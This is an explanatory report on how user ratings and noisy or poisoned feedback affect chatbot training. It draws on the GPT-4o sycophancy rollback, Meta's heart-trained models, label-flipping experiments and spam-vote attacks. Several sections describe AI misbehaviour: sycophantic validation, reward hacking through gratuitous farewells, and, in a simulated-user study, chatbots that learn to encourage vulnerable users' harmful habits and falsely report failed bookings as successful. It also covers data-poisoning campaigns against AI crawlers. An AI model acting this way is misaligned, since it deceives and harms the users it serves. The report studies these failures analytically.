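Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that two existing methods for combining people's preferences fail this test. With one of them, a single strategic person can, in the worst case, reduce the average value from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The proof relies on a feature that nobody cares about, such as emoji. Suppose nine people prefer a plain answer and a tenth prefers a worse one that contains emoji. By pretending to love emoji, the tenth person can make the worse answer appear valuable enough to outweigh the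 other nine. The researchers constructed this worst case for the proof, so we can't infer from it what one user could do to a real chatbot.

They also proved that full protection can greatly reduce the value people get from the result. In the worst case with $k$ people, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average value, or a tenth with ten people, and collecting more data does not help. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory. Under a strategyproof voting rule, either one fixed voter always decides, whatever everyone else wants, or the outcome always comes from the same two options, even if every voter prefers another.

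The median in the answer-length example avoids this problem because the options lie along a line and everyone prefers lengths near their own ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar restriction, assuming that the developer can adjust the average level of each feature independently, for example making answers politer without making them longer. Their method estimates each person's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Someone who pretends to love emoji adds only one high value among many when the median is taken.

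The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the estimates of people's weights are uncertain. What person $i$ can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as they judge more pairs. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\max_i \kappa_i^{*}\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_i^{*}$ is larger when person $i$'s pairs tell the developer less about the answers that the best model would give. Adding people reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of people doubles, each of them has to judge four times as many pairs to keep the second term the same.

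This method is a poor fit for thumbs ratings. Most of the students who rated comments from the essay tool did so only once, and one click is not enough to estimate a person's weights. The company also needs to know which ratings came from the same person, which is difficult if, like Anthropic, it separates feedback from user IDs. Chatbot users also write their own prompts and decide how often to rate, whereas in the theory everyone gets a fixed list.

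### Corrupting the data in protest

Some opponents of AI want to make the models less useful. An August 2026 TechRadar article, *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, describes an online movement that aims to do this by feeding misleading or corrupted material to future AI systems.

One such project, Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026. It tries to trick AI companies' web crawlers, programs that collect text from websites, into gathering poisoned training data. According to Futurism, a source told The Register, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

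Supporters of data poisoning have different reasons. In *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter interpreted the project as a way to make AI companies pay for data, by giving real data to those that pay and poison to those that take it without permission. Another replied that the project's site presents AI as a threat to resist. A third argued that making AI worse for a while would allow time for "real action".

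Poison Fountain doesn't use rating buttons. False thumbs ratings could serve the same aim, but there is no public evidence of an organised campaign to submit them for that purpose. Web pages are also more practical for protesters, because one page can reach every company whose crawler visits it, whereas a false rating reaches only one company and requires the protester to use its chatbot. Some individuals might still rate falsely because they enjoy the gesture, however small the effect. Protesters can also boycott the buttons or the whole product, which adds no false labels but leaves the company with fewer ratings from its critics.

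## What happened when companies trained models on user ratings?

Even sincere ratings can make a chatbot worse once a company trains on them. That seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes how the April update came about, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the model, then ran A/B tests with some users on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

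OpenAI's update added a reward signal built from thumbs ratings, along with changes meant to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company's automated tests looked good, but none of the checks required for a launch measured sycophancy.

OpenAI reports that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. The account in the Times suggests a clearer warning, since three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI chose to follow the good A/B results despite its testers' unease.

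The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

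The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI compares thumbs ratings, among other measures, in such tests, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up had an advantage. A good result could confirm that the training had worked, but it couldn't show whether approval was the right goal.

### How much did the thumbs contribute?

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, found that explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the longer one that followed a few days later.

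The longer statement is also more cautious. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have played a part. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. Neither statement gives the weight of the thumbs signal or compares the model with one trained without it, so outsiders can't work out how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Employees who spoke to the Times were more definite. They said the teams that examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

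Changes that look harmless alone can make a model favor flattery when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If another change raises approval's share to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. A company that tested each 20-point increase separately would see the honest answer score higher both times and miss the problem.

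The new thumbs signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy that spring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and he was including the late-March version that the company restored. Ratings may have shaped that version too, since OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models. But the company has not published enough to show whether they did.

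### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, add tests for sycophancy, and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured lasting usefulness. It did not say whether thumbs ratings were still part of a reward, or how much weight they had.

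In the same statement, OpenAI treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. HH did well on daily returns, so this measure would not have stopped its launch. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want more visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

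Sycophancy fell in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. According to OpenAI figures reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, the share of sycophantic answers in targeted tests dropped from 14.5% to under 6%. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from using ratings differently. Some users complained that the new model was colder.

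### Meta's heart reactions

Meta published much more detail about its own experiment. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers from the Meta AI chatbot. They first raised the proportion of answers with a heart from users to 10%.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both scored by reward models trained on expert annotators' choices. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. For each prompt, the language model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score.

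| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million messages, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live A/B test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one. The margins of error are wide, roughly 1% to 19% for the first and 19% to 37% for the second. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

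Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The researchers trained the helpfulness scorer using the Bradley–Terry model, under which the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. The moderate version's gap of 0.07 points means the annotator would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. Even the aggressive version was therefore only modestly less helpful than the baseline.

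Most visibly, answers became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end the conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and replied to one user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes.

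This is reward hacking, earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. Users didn't have to rate dishonestly to cause it. People had left hearts at the end of conversations they enjoyed, so training rewarded the farewells too. Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so answers scored for hearts were not also scored for helpfulness, which could have penalized unnecessary goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness.

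The heart model also penalised some proper refusals, because users rarely respond warmly to them. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. Unsafe answers still became slightly more common, though the aggressive version did no worse than the moderate one. The researchers give no margin of error for these figures.

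A side experiment suggests that using yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons caused little of the trouble. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, kept only one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs. The larger problem was therefore what people were using the heart to express.

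### Why predicting clicks is not enough

The heart model predicted hearts very well. Han and colleagues used it to score how ten earlier chat models responded to the same 10,000 prompts. None of the ten had been directly trained to earn hearts. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests. With only ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be between 0.80 and 0.99, but even 0.80 would make the score useful for forecasting how users will react to a release.

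An accurate forecast of clicks doesn't show that the clicked answers are good for people. With the aggressive version, the average predicted chance of a heart rose by about a third, close to the 28% rise in actual hearts. But helpfulness fell, and annotators would have liked the model less. The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. They recommend using it to approve releases only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

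A company needs separate evidence that rating clicks correlate with some benefit to users. Meta used retention as its evidence. Among new users, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for the number of prompts users sent on their first day and how often they generated images.

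The link between hearts and retention is weaker than it looks, because people who arrive excited about chatbots may leave more hearts and come back more often whatever answers they get. The A/B test avoided that problem by assigning users at random, but its published results cover hearts, not retention. Even a proven increase in retention wouldn't show that users were better off, since people also returned more often to HH.

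### An earlier success with BlenderBot 3x

Ratings did help an earlier Meta chatbot. In 2023, Xu and colleagues used conversations and ratings from BlenderBot 3 to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers judged 94.4% of its messages good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Users also liked more of its messages (3.47%, up from 2.12%) and disliked fewer (1.40%, down from 1.63%), though the user figures come from only 957 conversations.

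The researchers trained the bot on labels from a reward model, which they built from about 94,000 user ratings, 23,000 crowdworker judgements and several safety datasets. The reward model labelled past messages as good or bad, including those that nobody had rated. The bot learned to imitate the good messages, while a method called Cringe loss made the words in bad messages less likely than alternatives the bot might have chosen. The researchers then had the new bot write more messages, labelled those as well and trained again. The share of good messages was 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. The researchers also added simple rules to catch faults that the reward model had missed, such as repeated phrases.

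The users' ratings were less informative than the crowdworkers' labels. A reward model trained only on user ratings matched crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts 80.7% of the time, while one trained on about a quarter as many crowdworker labels matched them 88.8% of the time. Combining the ratings and labels, after removing users whose ratings looked unreliable, raised this only to 89.2%. But the test favoured the crowdworkers' labels because crowdworkers' judgements served as the right answers.

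Experiments on a smaller, 3-billion-parameter bot show where the clicks were useful. The table gives the share of new messages that the full reward model classed as good and how closely the bot's wording matched answers written by experts.

| Training data added | Classed as good | Match with expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' thumbs ratings used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
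| Labels from a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |

Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain. But a reward model trained only on those ratings achieved most of the improvement in the first measure, because it could label the great majority of messages that had no rating. Both scores measure quality only roughly, and the reward model was partly used to evaluate its own results.

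One likely reason ratings helped BlenderBot more than hearts helped Meta AI is that BlenderBot often wrote nonsense or went off topic. Users and crowdworkers both disliked this, so fixing it pleased both groups. A newer model makes fewer such mistakes, so a warmer tone may be the easiest way for it to earn more approval.

The training data also differed. BlenderBot's reward model learned from dislikes as well as likes, and crowdworkers' labels helped define what counted as good. Meta's heart model learned only what attracted hearts, so only the competing helpfulness and safety scores could correct for its errors.

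Crowdworkers both trained and tested BlenderBot 3x, which makes the 94.4% less independent than it sounds. They looked mainly for faults such as nonsense, repetition and offensive remarks, so a pleasant reply that agreed with a user's mistake might have passed. The same reward model also failed to make the smaller bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the bot's share of safe answers fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. That share rose above 99% when the researchers added examples of declining a sensitive topic, but the bot began to refuse too often, so they added examples of when not to decline.

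### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested in the laboratory what could happen if training on approval went much further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they replaced users with language models that wrote messages and rated answers. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

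The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and the researchers then used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

There were four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, and gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, and became more satisfied later in the conversation if they did. A third group asked political questions and liked answers that matched their views. The rest wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, and they rated the chatbot lower if it admitted this.

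Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of dangerous choices and agreed with extreme political views. It also told customers that failed bookings had succeeded. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed similar behaviour.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then made the harmful-habit setting more realistic by having only some users, the vulnerable ones, reward them. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and gave harmful encouragement low ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else suitable advice. This still happened when the backgrounds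 did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

Only 2% of users could have this effect because the chatbot could tell them apart from the other 98%. Suppose vulnerable users give a thumbs-up to 90% of harmful answers and 30% of good ones, and everyone else gives one to 10% of harmful answers and 80% of good ones. A chatbot that always answers well gets 79.0% thumbs-up, and one that always answers harmfully gets 11.6%. One that gives harmful answers only to vulnerable users gets 80.2%. Training therefore favours targeting them, and the company would see only a slight rise in its positivity rate.

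Standard tests could miss the problem too. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as before training. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved benchmark scores, which could give a company false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying about the booking to the subtler tactic of talking customers out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

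The study shows what this kind of training can produce, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in real products. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harm, and they acknowledge that real users don't typically rate this way in every setting. Real people also don't divide neatly into two groups, and they may rate too rarely for a model to learn who is vulnerable. Williams and colleagues cite supporting evidence from real people in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, where RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

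### When honest ratings do harm

Honest ratings can make a chatbot worse when a bad answer gets more approval than a better one. This may happen because users can't see the fault, as with a failed booking, or because they like it, as with unearned praise. It is less likely when the faults are as obvious as BlenderBot's nonsense.

The ratings must also influence training enough to outweigh the signals that reward the better answer. No single weight is safe for every model. Meta's moderate version lost little helpfulness with a weight of 0.1, but OpenAI's experience suggests that a signal that seems harmless alone can cause problems when other parts of training change.

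The harm is likely to reach users if the company judges the new model by the same user approval it trained the model to win. Meta could detect the harm from its aggressive version because it also measured helpfulness. An average over all users can still hide serious harm to a few, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious answers from the training conversations, where targeted behaviour is most likely to appear.

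## How much do random errors and widespread false ratings degrade a model?

Random mistakes in ratings mostly blur the difference between good and bad answers, and a company can make up for that by collecting more ratings. Mistakes that favour one kind of answer, such as those caused by a preference many users share, do more harm, and extra ratings don't correct them.

### How random flips weaken the signal

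Suppose an honest user would give an answer a thumbs-up with probability $p$, and every rating has the same chance $e$ of coming out reversed. The company then sees a thumbs-up with probability

$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

The first part counts the thumbs-ups that came through correctly, and the second counts the thumbs-downs that turned into thumbs-ups. For a better answer $A$ and a worse answer $B$, the lone $e$ appears in both probabilities and cancels, which leaves

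$$p'_A-p'_B=(1-2e)\,(p_A-p_B)$$

A smaller gap takes more ratings to detect. The random error in a measured percentage falls with the square root of the number of ratings, so halving the error takes four times as many. Measuring the shrunken gap with the same relative precision takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many ratings.

The table shows this for two answers that honest users would like 60% and 40% of the time. The last column gives the number of ratings each answer needs before the gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

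| Share of ratings flipped | Gap the company sees | $1/(1-2e)^2$ | Ratings needed per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 points | 1 | 48 |
| 10% | 16 points | 1.6 | 76 |
| 20% | 12 points | 2.8 | 137 |
| 30% | 8 points | 6.3 | 310 |
| 40% | 4 points | 25 | 1,250 |

The rule somewhat underestimates how many ratings are needed when most ratings are positive, as they are for Claude, because flips then also make the ratings more variable. If honest users liked the two answers 90% and 80% of the time, the company would need 4.6 times as many ratings if 20% were flipped and 49 times as many if 40% were.

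As long as $e$ is below one half, $1-2e$ is positive and the better answer still gets a higher share of thumbs-up on average, though the difference may be small. At exactly one half, every answer gets a thumbs-up half the time, so the ratings contain no information. Above one half, the worse answer gets the higher share.

A smaller gap between scores also means that reinforcement learning changes the model less. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the reward model gave "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.3, and training with $\beta=0.5$ raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.60 to 0.80. With 20% random flips, the scores would be 0.68 and 0.38, and training would raise the probability of "Canberra" to only 0.73. With 40%, it would rise to 0.65. A developer who knew the flip rate $e$ could undo this by multiplying $\beta$ by $1-2e$, but that would also magnify the effect of any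 chance errors in the scores.

### When users make one mistake more than the other

Real users may wrongly reject good answers more often than they wrongly accept bad ones. If $e_g$ is the chance that a good answer gets a thumbs-down and $e_b$ the chance that a bad one gets a thumbs-up, the gap between good and bad answers is

$$J=1-e_g-e_b$$

The crowdworkers' check of BlenderBot 3 gives a rough estimate of $J$. By their standard, users disliked about 37% of the good messages they rated and liked about 16% of the bad ones, so $J$ was about 0.47. Flipping 26% of accurate ratings at random would leave the same gap. Although the ratings were unreliable, users still liked good messages more often than bad ones.

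Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that $J$ also governs a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. In their simplified theory, the share $b$ of bad answers changes over time as

$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out, and noise only makes this take longer. If $J$ is negative, they take over. The researchers tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python programs while they deliberately corrupted the right-or-wrong rewards. Accuracy rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below.

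This is reassuring about random errors, but the setup differs from training on thumbs ratings. Each new program got its own score from a checker, so a mistaken high score on one attempt was unlikely to recur on the next. A reward model that has learned from thumbs ratings to overrate a certain phrase will overrate it every time.

Random flips make such errors more likely. Suppose a reward model learns about each kind of answer from 100 ratings. Chance alone gives each estimate a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 40% of ratings flip, a kind of answer that satisfies 10 points more users looks only 2 points better, so chance can easily decide which kind scores highest. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give more answers of that kind.

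*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) describes a simulation in which a separate model scored the answers in place of a human expert. The scores kept rising when the 3-billion-parameter reward model had learned from clean preferences. When it had learned from noisy ones, the scores began to fall later in training, and the chatbot moved further from its starting point. The chatbot trained with the clean reward model had a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the other. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a smaller share of wrong labels, 15% of the reward model's training data, also lowered the true quality score of every method tested.

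### Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Most experiments on label noise use pairs of answers. Researchers take a public dataset, swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs, and train a model on the result.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with DPO on 19,852 comparisons. They repeated the training three times at each flip rate, then used a reward model to compare the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's preference data and measured how often it ranked unseen pairs correctly, where guessing would score 50%. They also trained Mistral-7B with SimPO, a method related to DPO that needs no reference model, and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a public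 test that adjusts for answer length.

| Model and training method | What the percentage measures | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, DPO (Luo and colleagues) | Wins against training on original labels | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | – |
| Pythia-2.8B, DPO (Cho, Kim and Kim) | Unseen pairs ranked correctly | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO (Cho, Kim and Kim) | Length-adjusted wins on AlpacaEval 2 | 32.1 | – | 25.1 | – | – |

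Flipping 10% of labels did little damage, but with 30% flipped, the judge preferred the Qwen model's answers only about a third of the time. By the rule above, 19,852 comparisons with 30% of labels flipped contain about as much information as 3,200 clean ones. DPO can do worse than that suggests, because it may fit individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them.

Knowing the flip rate helps only partly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for robust DPO, which subtracts the expected contribution of flipped labels:

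$$L_{\mathrm{robust}}=\frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l)-e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Here $L(y_w,y_l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for one pair, and $L(y_l,y_w)$ is the loss with the two answers swapped. At $e=0.4$, the formula equals three times the first loss minus twice the second. The result is right on average, but it multiplies the effect of chance fluctuations in the data several times. At $e=0.5$, the formula divides by zero. When Luo and colleagues gave robust DPO the exact flip rate, its win rate at 30% flips was 40.0%, better than ordinary DPO's 34.5% but well short of 50%.

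Some other methods designed for noisy labels also performed poorly. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tested six of them on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 30% of labels flipped. Four won only 27% to 39% of comparisons against ordinary DPO trained on unflipped labels, while the other two won 57% and 62%. These figures are rough because the test had only 80 questions and one training run per setting. One method scored 10 points higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%, which is probably chance.

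*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) also found that performance falls faster as noise increases. When total noise was below 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. This is consistent with the number of labels needed, which quadruples as the share of flipped labels rises from 30% to 40%. Training still helped with 45% noise but did harm when the labels were completely random.

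Labels in the "0% flipped" column can still be wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to look for mistakes in two public datasets, which flagged 25% of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20% in a dataset of text summaries. DPO worked better after the researchers reversed the flagged labels, so most of them were probably wrong. If 15% of labels are already wrong at random and a researcher flips 30%, 36% end up wrong rather than 45%, because some of the flips correct existing mistakes. The experiments therefore measure the harm from adding noise to whatever errors the labels already had.

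None of these experiments flipped thumbs ratings. A reversed pair mislabels two answers, while a flipped thumbs rating mislabels only one, so the two kinds of error may degrade a model by different amounts. All the models in the table are also small by current standards.

### Errors that depend on the answer

The better answer is sure to keep its lead only if errors are equally likely on every answer. Suppose honest users would like 70% of short answers and 60% of long ones. If 15% of ratings are flipped at random, the figures become 64% and 57%, so short answers stay ahead. But suppose users misrate 30% of short answers, perhaps because they judge them before reading them properly, and no long ones. If the two kinds are equally common, 15% of ratings are again wrong, but short answers fall to 58% while long ones stay at 60%. The company would wrongly conclude that users prefer long answers,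 and collecting more ratings of this kind would only make it more confident.

Cho, Kim and Kim flipped preference labels according to the length of the answers, so that the wrong labels favoured shorter ones. With 10% of labels flipped, Pythia's accuracy under DPO fell to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. Random flips at the same rate left it at 62.3%. Dr. DPO, a method designed to cope with noisy labels, did better than ordinary DPO at 10% but worse from 20% upwards, and its accuracy was 44.9% at 40%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise found that DPO and SimPO lost accuracy quickly when the chance of a flip depended on the example.

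In a simulation, Luo and colleagues trained a simple model to recover a known set of preferences after flipping 10% to 40% of the labels, then measured the angle between the true and learned preferences. The average angle under DPO was 0.383 when the flips were random and 0.591 when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting for the overall flip rate restored the strength of the learned preferences but left both angles almost unchanged.

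The 2024 noise experiments seem to contradict this, since they found that the rate of noise mattered and the type did not. They compared only three types, so the result may not extend to errors tied to a feature as easy to learn as length. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty automatic checkers, concludes that harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. It rates the evidence as strong in a few settings and thin elsewhere. Farewells were easy to reproduce, which helps explain why Meta's heart-trained models overused them.

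### What hostile users did to a small classifier

Meta's SafetyMix benchmark simulates deliberate mislabelling. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built it from messages that crowdworkers had correctly labelled as safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and changed some users' labels to imitate different kinds of troll. Half of the users were always honest.

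The researchers trained a classifier with 128 million parameters on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones. They gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight in the score, so guessing would produce an error rate of about 50%. The table shows the results of ordinary training, which treats every label as correct.

| The other half of the users | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Also honest | 4% |
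| Lazy: give 80% of messages a random label | 16% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% |
| Submit only disguised unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% |
| Reverse 80% of labels, on messages that are hard to classify | 29% |
| Reverse 80% of labels, on ordinary messages | 31% |

A random label is right half the time, so lazy users mislabelled 40% of their messages, or 20% of the whole training set. Deliberate flippers mislabelled 80% of their messages, or 40% of the whole set. By the rule for random flips, 200 labels with 20% errors are as useful as about 72 correct ones, while 200 labels with 40% errors are as useful as only about eight. This difference helps explain why deliberate flipping did so much more damage than lazy labelling.

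When Ju and colleagues left out the flippers' data and trained the classifier only on the honest half, its error rate fell from 31% to 8%.

Users who marked everything safe did about as much damage as those who marked everything unsafe, though they probably gave far fewer false labels. Only 10% of the original messages were unsafe. If the training sample had the same mix, the first group mislabelled about 5% of the training set and the second about 45%. But the first group's false labels were on the rare unsafe examples, which were the most important for training the classifier.

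These error rates don't apply directly to a large chat model. Mistakes are less likely to average out across two hundred labels than across the hundreds of thousands a popular chatbot can collect. Assuming that half of all users are hostile is also extreme. On BlenderBot 3, about a fifth of the ratings came from hostile conversations, and much of that feedback seemed genuine. Sorting messages into safe and unsafe is also simpler than writing good answers. But errors could do more harm in a chat model, because reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's mistake and turn it into a repeated behaviour, whereas a classifier's mistake affects only one message.

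### A protest by 1% of raters

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's raters always press the wrong button, on every topic, perhaps in protest against AI. If they rate as often as everyone else, $e=0.01$. The gap between good and bad answers shrinks by 2%, from 20 points to 19.6 in the first example, and the company needs about 4% more ratings for the same precision. A positivity rate of 80% would drop to 79.4%. Training on a million ratings would be like training on about 960,000 honest ones, and users would be unlikely to notice the difference.

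Existing mistakes wouldn't make the protest more effective. If 20% of ratings were already wrong at random, the protest would reduce the remaining signal from 60% to 58.8%. This is again a loss of 2%, so the company would again need 4% more ratings.

However, the false ratings would be concentrated among thumbs-downs, which are rarer. If honest users give 90% thumbs-up, then out of 100,000 ratings the protesters supply 900 false thumbs-downs and honest users supply 9,900 real ones, so about 8% of all thumbs-downs are false. These false thumbs-downs matter more if the company follows the advice for KTO and gives each thumbs-down six to nine times the weight of a thumbs-up.

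The result depends most on how often protesters rate answers. If they rate ten times as often as others, they supply 9% of all ratings, and the company needs 1.5 times as many ratings. A protest by 1% of all *users* could be far worse, because most users rarely rate answers. Suppose honest users rate 0.6% of answers, the rate in Google's Cider Chat, and protesters rate every answer they receive. The protesters would then supply about 63% of the ratings. If the company counted every rating equally, bad answers would score higher than good ones.

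The estimate also assumes that protesters choose their prompts like everyone else and spread their false ratings evenly. If they all targeted the same topic, they could make up most of its raters. Attackers also have far more power when they can choose the training content. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. That attacker supplied the content of the emails, whereas the protesters in this example only reverse their ratings of ordinary conversations.

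### Mass false feedback on other products

Email spammers have submitted false feedback on a large scale. Webmail services learn partly from users marking messages as "spam" or "not spam". In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of these votes from a large webmail provider and described how spammers used bots to control many stolen accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes caused the filter to treat spam as legitimate, so spammers could keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer.

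Gmail faced similar attacks. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Google's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but didn't say how much spam got through.

People have also organised false ratings with no prospect of profit. In 2017, according to Bursztein, users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores.

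None of these works reports a campaign of false thumbs ratings on a chatbot. The closest chatbot case that Ju and colleagues cite is Microsoft's Tay, a 2016 experiment in which people tried to teach the bot bad behaviour by talking to it.

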